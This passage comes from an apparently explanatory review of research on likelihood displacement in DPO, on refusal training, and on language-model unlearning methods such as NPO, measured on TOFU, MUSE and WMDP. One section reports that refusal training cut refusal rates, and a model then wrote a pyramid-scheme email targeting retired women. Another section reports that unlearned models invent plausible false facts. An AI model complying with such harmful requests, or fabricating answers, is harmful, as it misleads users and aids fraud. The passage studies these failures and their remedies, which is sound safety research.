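Researchers had blamed displacement on interference between many training examples, models with too little capacity, and long responses. None of these can explain a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.03 in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers. Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage, though in that case only Gemma-2B shifted towards words with a different meaning. OLMo-1B gave a similar result when IPO replaced DPO. The probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while Yes and Sure became more likely.

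Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so the preferred word may have risen first or recovered later. Razin and colleagues also list the tokens that had gained the most probability after 5, 25 and 100 steps, and these lists are less alarming. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained probability in all eight stable runs after five steps, by 0.40 on average. After 25 steps, however, the biggest gainers were "no" and "No" with a space in front, which had gained 0.90 and 0.09, leaving almost nothing for "Yes". In Gemma-2B, "No" was the biggest gainer throughout and ended 0.84 above its starting probability. "yes" or "Yeah" appeared among the top gainers in only a few runs, early on.

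The catastrophic phase was short, but ordinary preference training passes over each pair only once or a few times, so it could easily stop during such a phase.

### Why the wrong word can gain

The explanation lies in the last step of a language model, where it scores possible next tokens. At each position, the model produces a hidden vector $h$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score before the softmax is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

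For a pair of one-token answers, the log of the ratio between their probabilities is $(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) \cdot h$, because the softmax's normalising term cancels. This log ratio increases fastest when the hidden vector $h$ moves in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Every token's score depends on the same $h$, so the move also changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$. The tokens with the largest dot product gain most.

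A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can favour the wrong word. The first coordinate measures how strongly a word negates, and the second measures some unrelated property. No is (2, 0), Never is (3, −2) and Yes is (−2, 1), so No minus Never is (−1, 2). Moving the hidden vector by a quarter of this difference has the following effect.

| Word | Word vector | Inner product with (−1, 2) | Probability before | Probability after |
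|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Never | (3, −2) | −7 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The step lowers the loss by making No 21 times as likely as Never, up from 6 times. But the two words share most of their negation, which the subtraction cancels. Because Never has more negation than No, what remains points slightly away from negation. Yes gains the most, although it isn't in the pair.

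Real word vectors have many more dimensions, none of them labeled. Razin and colleagues took the difference between the two word vectors and split it into a part along the preferred word's vector and a part at right angles to it. In all six pairs the part at right angles was longer, so words unrelated to the preferred one can become more likely. The imbalance between the parts doesn't predict how much harm follows, though. It was largest for Gemma-2B with No and Never, where the part at right angles measured 3.14 and the other 0.16, yet No ended up far more likely than before.

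Training changes the word vectors as well as the hidden vector. With both included, and with $p^+$, $p^-$ and $p_z$ for the current probabilities, the preferred word's log probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p^+ = w\Big[\,m \;-\; (1 - p^+ + p^-)\; W_{y^+}\!\cdot W_{y^-} \;-\; \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} p_z\; W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})\Big]$$

The weight $w$ is positive, and the terms in $m$ can only raise the preferred word's probability. The second term lowers it when the two word vectors are similar, and the third lowers it when the vectors of other likely words align with the difference between those two. In the two-dimensional example, updating the word vectors too would slow the initial decline in No's probability by a little over half, but the probability would still fall.

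Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word can lose probability only if the hidden vector $h$ moves. If $h$ stays fixed and only the word vectors change, the upward push on the preferred word outweighs the downward push on the rejected one. They therefore argue that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived with $h$ fixed, does not fully explain displacement.

### A similarity score for whole responses

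Longer responses involve many hidden vectors, but the underlying comparison is simple. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$, the difference between the two responses' gradients. The preferred response's log probability therefore changes in proportion to

$$g^+ \cdot (g^+ - g^-) = \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

and falls whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is greater than $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives conditions of this type for a whole family of losses and calls the problem gradient entanglement. If the two gradients point in similar directions and have similar lengths, the two probabilities will probably rise together or fall together. *Stable Preference Optimization* puts the emphasis on length. When the preferred response has the longer gradient, its probability is certain to rise, whatever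 the angle between the two. When it has the shorter one, only the fall of the rejected response is certain.

Computing two full gradients for every pair in a dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, which needs only one forward pass over the data and no training. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces at each position of the preferred response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

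$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

The score is the rejected response's overlap with the preferred response, minus the preferred response's overlap with itself. If the preferred response's vector $S^+$ is (3, 1) and the rejected response's vector $S^-$ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $S^-$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. Higher scores should go with larger drops in the preferred response's probability.

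The score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, but it is an approximation, so whether it works has to be tested empirically. The exact theorem multiplies each product of two hidden vectors by its own coefficient, between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues replaced all the coefficients with 1 because, on average, over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they checked. They also treated hidden vectors as free parameters, although a network computes them all with shared weights, and they analysed only the direction of change at a given moment.

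To test it, they scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch of DPO. In every model, the scores perfectly ranked the subsets by how much the probability of the preferred responses changed. The higher a subset's scores, the more that probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose.

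They repeated the test with two other ways of ranking pairs. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement in 2024. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden vectors. Neither identified the pairs that cause displacement, since the probability of the preferred responses rose in almost every subset. CHES also did better than both on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO.

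Some of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. In one high-scoring pair, both responses explain how to make a messy fishtail braid, but the preferred one has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564. In one low-scoring pair, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one has 16 tokens and almost no content. Razin and colleagues noticed the pattern but did not test length alone as a predictor. For the refusal experiment, they calculated the score with the average hidden vector of each response instead of the sum.

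The score also treats each pair separately. In a separate theorem, Razin and colleagues show that other pairs in the dataset can further lower a preferred response's probability, even when those pairs contain quite different responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reviews the proposed explanations, states the result cautiously, saying that pairs with similar responses "might contribute more than others" to displacement.

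### Training two models to refuse

The refusal experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests that a safe model should turn down. Razin and colleagues dropped 15 that had no suitable human-labelled answers and used 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, for training. They wanted to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests.

For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model itself, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. They then ran one epoch of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, which was about a dozen updates of 32 pairs each.

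Training reduced the loss as intended, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on held-out test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpful answers for their own sake, so these drops did not come from the tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness that often occurs in safety training.

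The preference pairs explain much of the drop in refusals. Because the models were already cautious, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. One prompt was a request for an email to draw retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had refused it twice in nearly the same words, and the reward model had labeled one refusal as preferred and the other as rejected. After training, the model wrote the email. This resembles the pairing of "No" with "Never", but with two similar refusals instead of two negative words. The log probability of the preferred refusals fell by an average of 48 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 59 in Gemma-2B-IT.

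Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the reward model ranked some responses oddly and taught the models something unintended.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, about as they had on the full dataset. The drop after training on two non-refusals is harder to explain from the one-word experiments. If probability moved from preferred answers to their opposites, training on two compliant answers should have produced more refusals. Similar pairs clearly cause problems here, but a shift of probability to the opposite meaning doesn't explain every case. For long responses, they say it is difficult to describe in general which ones gain probability.

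The training settings may have contributed too. For each model, the researchers chose the largest learning rate that still left the loss lower after an epoch than before it. This is reasonable when the loss is the only guide, but it favours large changes to the model. They do not report refusal rates for gentler settings.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three changes, and each prevented the drop in refusals. The first added an SFT term to the loss. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each of which contained a refusal and a non-refusal. Various other models wrote these answers, and people labelled them. The third kept the original loss and the model's own answers but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

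| Training | Effect on refusal rate | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | large drop | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | no drop | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | no drop | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | rise, larger than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The last row shows that filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's strength to give the most refusals. The preferred responses still became much less likely, but the probability they lost must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes the displacement benign.

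Filtering to 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, so if the batch size was still 32, one epoch was a single update. The comparison has no run on a *random* 5% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from which pairs were kept and how much from training less. But training less cannot explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, and above that refusal rates began to drop again.

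Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. If over 70% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pairs were double refusals and about 74% of all its answers were refusals, mixed pairs made up at most around 9% of the data. This estimate is rough because Razin and colleagues sampled the training pairs at a slightly higher temperature than the answers they used to measure refusal rates. In a task like this, a developer could get much of the benefit by using the judge model's existing labels to discard pairs whose two answers are the same type. A score based on hidden vectors would be more useful for general instruction data, which has no such labels, but Razin and colleagues leave testing it there to future work.

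Discarding pairs also loses any useful information they contain. *ComPO* (2025) keeps the pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods, but learns from them without the gradient of the DPO loss, which is least reliable on those pairs. It makes small random changes to the model's parameters, compares the model before and after each change, and combines the comparisons into an update.

The gold pairs worked even though they came from other models, which seems to conflict with the finding that off-policy rejected answers are riskier. But unlike the original pairs, they always contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, and Razin and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high for them. The contrast probably mattered most.

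*More is Less* (2025) gives a reason not to generalise from them. It compares ways of building preference data for DPO safety training and finds that models trained on their own responses resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than models trained on responses from people or other models. The most harmful method used a stronger model's answers as the preferred responses. When outside answers were paired with the model's own, the loss fell quickly but safety was poor, possibly because the model learned to tell the two sources apart by style. The gold pairs avoided that particular shortcut because both answers in a pair came from outside. Together, the two studies suggest that the answers in a pair should differ in little besides whether they refuse.

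An SFT term can keep the preferred responses likely without protecting everything else the model does. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO and an SFT term on questions about company filings. The preferred responses stayed close to their original likelihood, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from pushing down the rejected ones. Accuracy at extracting three facts from a passage barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task with no examples in the preference data, fell by 30 percentage points. Yuan did not test refusals, and because there was no run without the SFT term, the cause of the drop remains open.

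### How often refusal training goes wrong

Likelihood displacement is easy to reproduce. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on held-out test data as well as in training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) traces it partly to DPO's built-in measure of distance from the reference model. There is much less evidence for catastrophic displacement, at least for refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that it happens everywhere. They note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

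The experiments that found fewer refusals after refusal training used two small models and a few hundred prompts, with no other kind of data mixed in. Other developers have used DPO to make models safer without seeing this effect. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to raise the share of safe responses from 86% to 94% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and slightly on two other safety tests. But the model also refused more harmless requests, and its score on XSTest, which checks for these needless refusals, fell from 92% to 81%. With a more standard way of choosing the preference pairs, the share of safe responses reached 100%, but the XSTest score fell as low as 52%.

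*MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach several small models to refuse attacks disguised as ordinary requests to use software tools. The training had limited success, but it did not make the models refuse less. Before training, no model refused more than 25% of the attacks by the strictest measure. Afterwards the best one, Llama-3.1-8B, refused only about a third. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a larger model, OLMo-32B, on questions about culture after each stage of its training. The refusal rate rose at each stage, including DPO, and the answers the model did give became no less accurate.

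None of these studies repeats the SORRY-Bench set-up, in which most pairs contrast one refusal with another. That set-up can arise in practice, because some developers train in rounds and sample new pairs from the latest version of the model each time. If the first round makes the model refuse more often, a larger share of the next round's pairs will consist of two refusals.

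## Unlearning from rejected answers alone: fictitious authors and NPO

Preference training makes rejected answers less likely and preferred answers more likely at the same time, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. In unlearning, a developer has text that the model should no longer reproduce and often has no preferred answer to replace it. Training can then consist only of making the unwanted text less likely.

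To check that unlearning has worked, a developer would normally have to train a second model without the text to be forgotten, which is far too expensive for a large model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using invented text.

### Two hundred invented authors

For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each made up of 20 question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues fixed details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, because in a trial version most authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title. They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs.

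The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The questions and answers about these authors are the forget set, and those about the remaining authors are the retain set. The retain model is a fresh copy of the original model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Since the facts in the forget set appear nowhere else, the retain model shows what perfect forgetting looks like.

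Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives her genre as romance. A model that has learned the correct genre has a low ratio. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set, and its p-value is the forget quality. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 means that the test does not distinguish the two models.

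Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A single very low score reduces the harmonic mean sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on how different the models are. Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned model has a forget quality of about 0.001 on the 1% task and $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the 10% task, although it has learned the facts about both groups of authors. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

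### Why gradient ascent collapses

The obvious method is gradient ascent, which minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the forget set. Its gradient on a token's logit grows in magnitude as the token becomes less probable, from 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 at 0.01. It then stays close to 1 however improbable the token becomes, and the loss has no lower limit. Because the same parameters produce all of the model's other text, the continued updates damage that text too.

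Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with two kinds of protection for the retain set, and training the model to answer "I don't know". None of the four methods worked. On the 1% task, none reached a forget quality of 0.05 even after ten epochs. On the larger tasks, any model with a high forget quality was unusable. After two epochs, one model began a sensible sentence about an author's career and then repeated the word "running". The squeezing effect would produce such repetition, though Maini and colleagues did not test for it.

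The damage was greatest on subjects close to the forgotten one. Combining gradient ascent on 5% of the fictitious authors with SFT on the retain set made Llama-2-7B's answers about the retained authors much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its answers about world facts hardly changed.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the failure catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their runs, gradient ascent soon drove utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell as well, possibly because continued training made the model rank true answers below false ones. There is no particular reason to expect that ranking from the retain model, so a model that has it no longer resembles the retain model.

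### From DPO to NPO

Zhang and colleagues treated each answer in the forget set as a rejected response with no preferred partner. They took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred response's term. Writing $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

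The reference model here is the model before unlearning. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, and the factor $2/\beta$ in the loss makes the weight start at exactly 1. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

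| Fall in log probability | $r^\beta$ | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.00009 | 1 |

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as the answer's probability falls. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight is still 0.76 after the log-probability has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any $r$, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

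To see how much the weight slows training, suppose an unweighted step always lowers the log probability by 1. Gradient ascent then needs 50 steps for a fall of 50 and 100 steps for a fall of 100. With the NPO weight and $\beta = 0.1$, the same falls take about 760 and 110,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler model, on a forget set whose examples have little in common. In that setting, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In this sense NPO diverges exponentially more slowly, though it still diverges because the weight never reaches zero.

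The weight also depends only on how far an answer's probability has dropped, not on how likely the answer was initially. This does little harm in TOFU, because fine-tuning has made all the answers likely. But as in DPO, even an answer that the model would never have written starts with the full weight.

### What NPO achieved on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran ten epochs of unlearning on the chat version of Llama-2-7B and averaged the results over five runs. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO got above 0.05 in forget quality. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss (ordinary SFT on the retain set alongside the unlearning) did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent reached its best forget quality on the 1% task at the sixth update and then deteriorated quickly. A developer could in principle stop at the right moment, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in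 when it came.

They expected the retain loss to protect utility, but it also improved forgetting. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as they increased its weight from 0 to 2, then dropped by the time the weight reached 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong name or place, much as the retain model would.

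The researchers then tried larger forget sets. With the standard weights, NPO with a retain loss passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 20% and 30% of the authors, but reached only about 0.001 at 50%. Raising the retain loss weight to 5 was enough to pass at 50%, and a weight of 12 was enough at 90%, with utility above 0.55 in both cases. No earlier method had passed even at 10%. At 90%, though, only 20 authors remain in the retain set, and the retain loss is weighted so heavily that a good part of the training is ordinary fine-tuning on them.

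Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison on the 10% task in *Distribution Preference Optimization*. Their figures help separate the effect of the NPO weight from that of the retain loss. Each row is from the epoch with the best forget quality.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
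| Gradient ascent with retain loss | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The model trained with NPO alone lost nearly all its utility, so NPO's divergence, though exponentially slower than gradient ascent's, was still too fast for a run of this length. Adding the retain loss preserved most of the utility under both methods. NPO's weight on the gradient improved forget quality, which was poor under gradient ascent with or without the retain loss.

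### NPO on later benchmarks

TOFU is still the de facto testbed for unlearning (*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, 2025), but its facts are few, recently learned and separate from everything else the model knows. MUSE and WMDP are harder in this respect. MUSE tests whether a model can forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, and WMDP tests whether it can lose hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from its original training. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought all three benchmarks into one framework in *OpenUnlearning* and compared eight methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO without the reference model, ranked first, though they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

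On the news part of MUSE, Qin and colleagues found that NPO forgot either too much or too little. Without a retain loss, the model's score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget fell from 62.9 to 0, and its score on those it was meant to keep fell from 54.3 to 0. With a retain loss, it scored 40.5 on the articles it was meant to keep, but still 54.6 on those it was meant to forget. A model retrained without the latter scored 33.1 on them, so NPO with a retain loss produced little more than a quarter of the drop that retraining did.

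Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, tested Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP. The questions are multiple choice, and guessing gives about 25% accuracy. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in the same format, measures the effect on the model's other knowledge.

| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7% | 58.1% |
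| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| NPO | 62.7% | 56.9% |
| NPO with retain loss | 63.2% | 57.7% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| RMU with retain data | 31.9% | 57.2% |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on everything, while NPO changed almost nothing. This agrees with the analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), where gradient ascent removed targeted data more strongly than NPO. RMU, the best method in the table, scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted material rather than lowering the probability of any text.

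NPO can also do great damage. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that models answered very few general-knowledge questions correctly after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or their variants. Together, the two studies suggest that for this kind of knowledge, there may be few or no settings in which NPO removes enough without damaging the rest.

### Good scores with nonsensical answers

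TOFU's forget quality is based on the probabilities of sentences written in advance, so it doesn't measure what the model writes when asked about a forgotten author. Zhang and colleagues showed sample answers from NPO with a retain loss that were fluent and wrong, as they should be, but other researchers found many answers that were not fluent. When asked which award one author had won, the NPO model in Qin and colleagues' comparison produced a string of the words "nor" and "hopefully". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had already reported that several unlearning methods gave mostly nonsensical answers about forgotten authors.

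Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. Their first score, forget utility, is based on whether another model, GPT-4o mini, judges an answer plausible and consistent with the question. The second, cleanness, runs every answer through a gibberish detector and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the results with those of the retain model. These are their results on the 10% task, where all three unlearning methods include a retain loss:

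| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Cleanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| Retain model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

NPO looks close to ideal on the two original measures, but on the new ones it gives sensible answers about the forgotten authors only about a fifth of the time. Nonsense answers can defeat the purpose of unlearning for privacy, because anyone who asks about a person and gets gibberish can guess that the developer removed something.

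Mekala and colleagues attribute this to NPO giving the model no guidance about what to write instead. The retain loss raises the probability of good answers only for other prompts. On the prompts being forgotten, the probability removed from the rejected answers moves to whatever the model already tends to write, as it does when DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) likewise observes that such methods usually handle the replacement behaviour only indirectly.

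### Putting a preferred answer back

AltPO, the last row of the table, is Mekala and colleagues' own method. They prompt the model to rewrite each answer in the forget set with different facts, then use these invented answers as the preferred responses in a DPO loss and the true answer as the rejected one. They use several alternatives for each question so that the model does not simply become confident in one new false answer. Since the model wrote the alternatives, it needs to change less to produce them than to answer every question with "I don't know". Forget utility rises from 0.20 to 0.86. The gain in forget quality is smaller and less certain, because Qin and colleagues measured only 0.58 for AltPO on the same task, even in the best of five runs.

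Gu and colleagues object to the goal because they consider it dishonest for a model to replace a forgotten fact with a plausible invention, and worse for the user than openly admitting ignorance. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it increased the risk of heart disease. After unlearning, a model trained with RMU made up a description of the drug, and one trained with NPO repeated abnormal tokens. All nine methods they tested failed their standard of honesty in some way. Models trained with NPO and its relatives often chose "I don't know" when a multiple-choice test offered it as an answer, but they chose the option in the same position about as often when it was a remark about liking the weather in California.

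The two groups want different things, so a better benchmark score cannot settle their disagreement. TOFU defines success as matching the retain model, which generates made-up details about authors who were not in its training data. That may be acceptable for a fictional novelist, but it is harder to defend for a medicine, or for a real person who asked a company to delete their data and would now have false biographies generated about them.

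For safety training, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found another source of preferred answers. They had noticed that the preferred responses in human-labelled safety data are often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and sometimes toxic themselves. Their method, D2O, therefore discards them and keeps only the human-labelled rejected responses. In place of each preferred response it uses $K = 11$ responses $y_i$ sampled from the model, and the margin becomes

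$$m = \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. Averaging means that one bad sample does little harm. They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored harmfulness, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original Alpaca. Ties were possible, so a win rate below 50% does not have to mean a worse model.

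| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20% |
| D2O without the sampled responses | −0.91 | 34% |
| DPO on the full human-labelled dataset | −3.16 | 40% |
| DPO on the same data as D2O | −2.97 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 62% |
| D2O without instructions for sampling | 1.09 | 22% |

The third row is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor, so the comparison shows fairly directly what a positive signal adds to it. MMLU stayed at its original level under D2O, though helpfulness declined somewhat. The last row complicates the claim that rejected answers are enough. The human labels mark only what to avoid, but when sampling responses, Duan and colleagues normally gave the model various instructions, including moral ones, which supply a good deal of information about what to do. Without these instructions, harmfulness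 hardly improved, and D2O did worse than with no sampled responses at all.

Qin and colleagues wanted a positive signal that needs no written answers. Their method, DiPO, works on next-token probabilities. At each position it takes the tokens with the highest scores, for instance the top 5%, and constructs two artificial distributions, one with those scores raised and one with them lowered. On the forget set, a loss modelled on DPO moves the model towards the lowered distribution and away from the raised one. On the retain set, it does the reverse.

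Suppose four tokens have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Halving only the top score gives 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The target therefore spreads probability over the alternatives, whereas squeezing would concentrate it on the most likely one. On TOFU's 10% task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86, against 0.45 for NPO with a retain loss, at about the same utility. The advantage only partly carried over to the news articles in MUSE, where DiPO preserved nearly all of the knowledge it was meant to keep, but its score on the forgotten articles was 53.2, only slightly better than NPO's 54.6.

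### Pushing down fewer tokens

Most words in an answer to be forgotten are harmless. In a sentence that gives an author's birthplace, only the name of the city needs to be forgotten, but NPO makes the whole sentence less likely, including words that the model needs elsewhere. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, attribute much of the lost utility to this. In their tests on TOFU's 5% task, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11.

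They first sort the words of each answer into unwanted and general ones. ChatGPT can do this directly. For texts that are too long for ChatGPT, they hide one word at a time from DistilBERT, a small language model, and count the word as general if the model predicts it correctly. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words was not enough to preserve utility, which still fell by 74%. The general words became less likely even though NPO was not applied to them.

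Two changes to the loss helped. One adds an SFT term on the general words, and the other replaces the probability of an unwanted token with its raw score before the softmax. A token's probability can fall because its own score drops or because other tokens' scores rise, and Zhou and colleagues wanted only the drop in its own score. With both changes, the model kept 70% utility on the 10% task and had the best forget quality of the methods they compared. But on MUSE, it lost all its utility without a retain loss, as NPO did. With a retain loss, it kept far more utility than NPO on the Harry Potter books (40.2 against 10.6) but less than SimNPO (52.7).

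The method in *CALIBURN*, also known as CATNIP, needs no sorting. Yang and colleagues compute a separate weight for every token from the model's current confidence in it. In the NPO loss they replace the reference model's probability with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the weight becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1-p)^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 1.98, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.02. The push therefore nearly stops once a token is rare, whether training made it rare or it started that way. NPO's weight lacks this protection, but the push in unlikelihood training fades in a similar way.

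An experiment with only 132 questions and answers about Harry Potter tested the two parts of the idea separately. Before unlearning, the model scored 40.0 on a test of its knowledge of the books. The full method reduced this score to 0.7 and lowered the model's MMLU score by little more than one point. With a fixed reference model, the score on the books test was 21.2, and with one weight for the whole answer it was 35.0, so both parts were necessary for the full reduction.

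Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell to 28.4%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 51.4%. This was the best balance among the methods that use only the text to be forgotten. RMU, which also trains on text the model should keep, caused slightly less forgetting but lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point.

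## Training a model to leave a subject alone: the Pink Elephant experiment

Unlearning aims to remove a subject from a model permanently, but many developers only need a model that avoids the subject in one product and can still discuss it in others. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train this behavior in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*.

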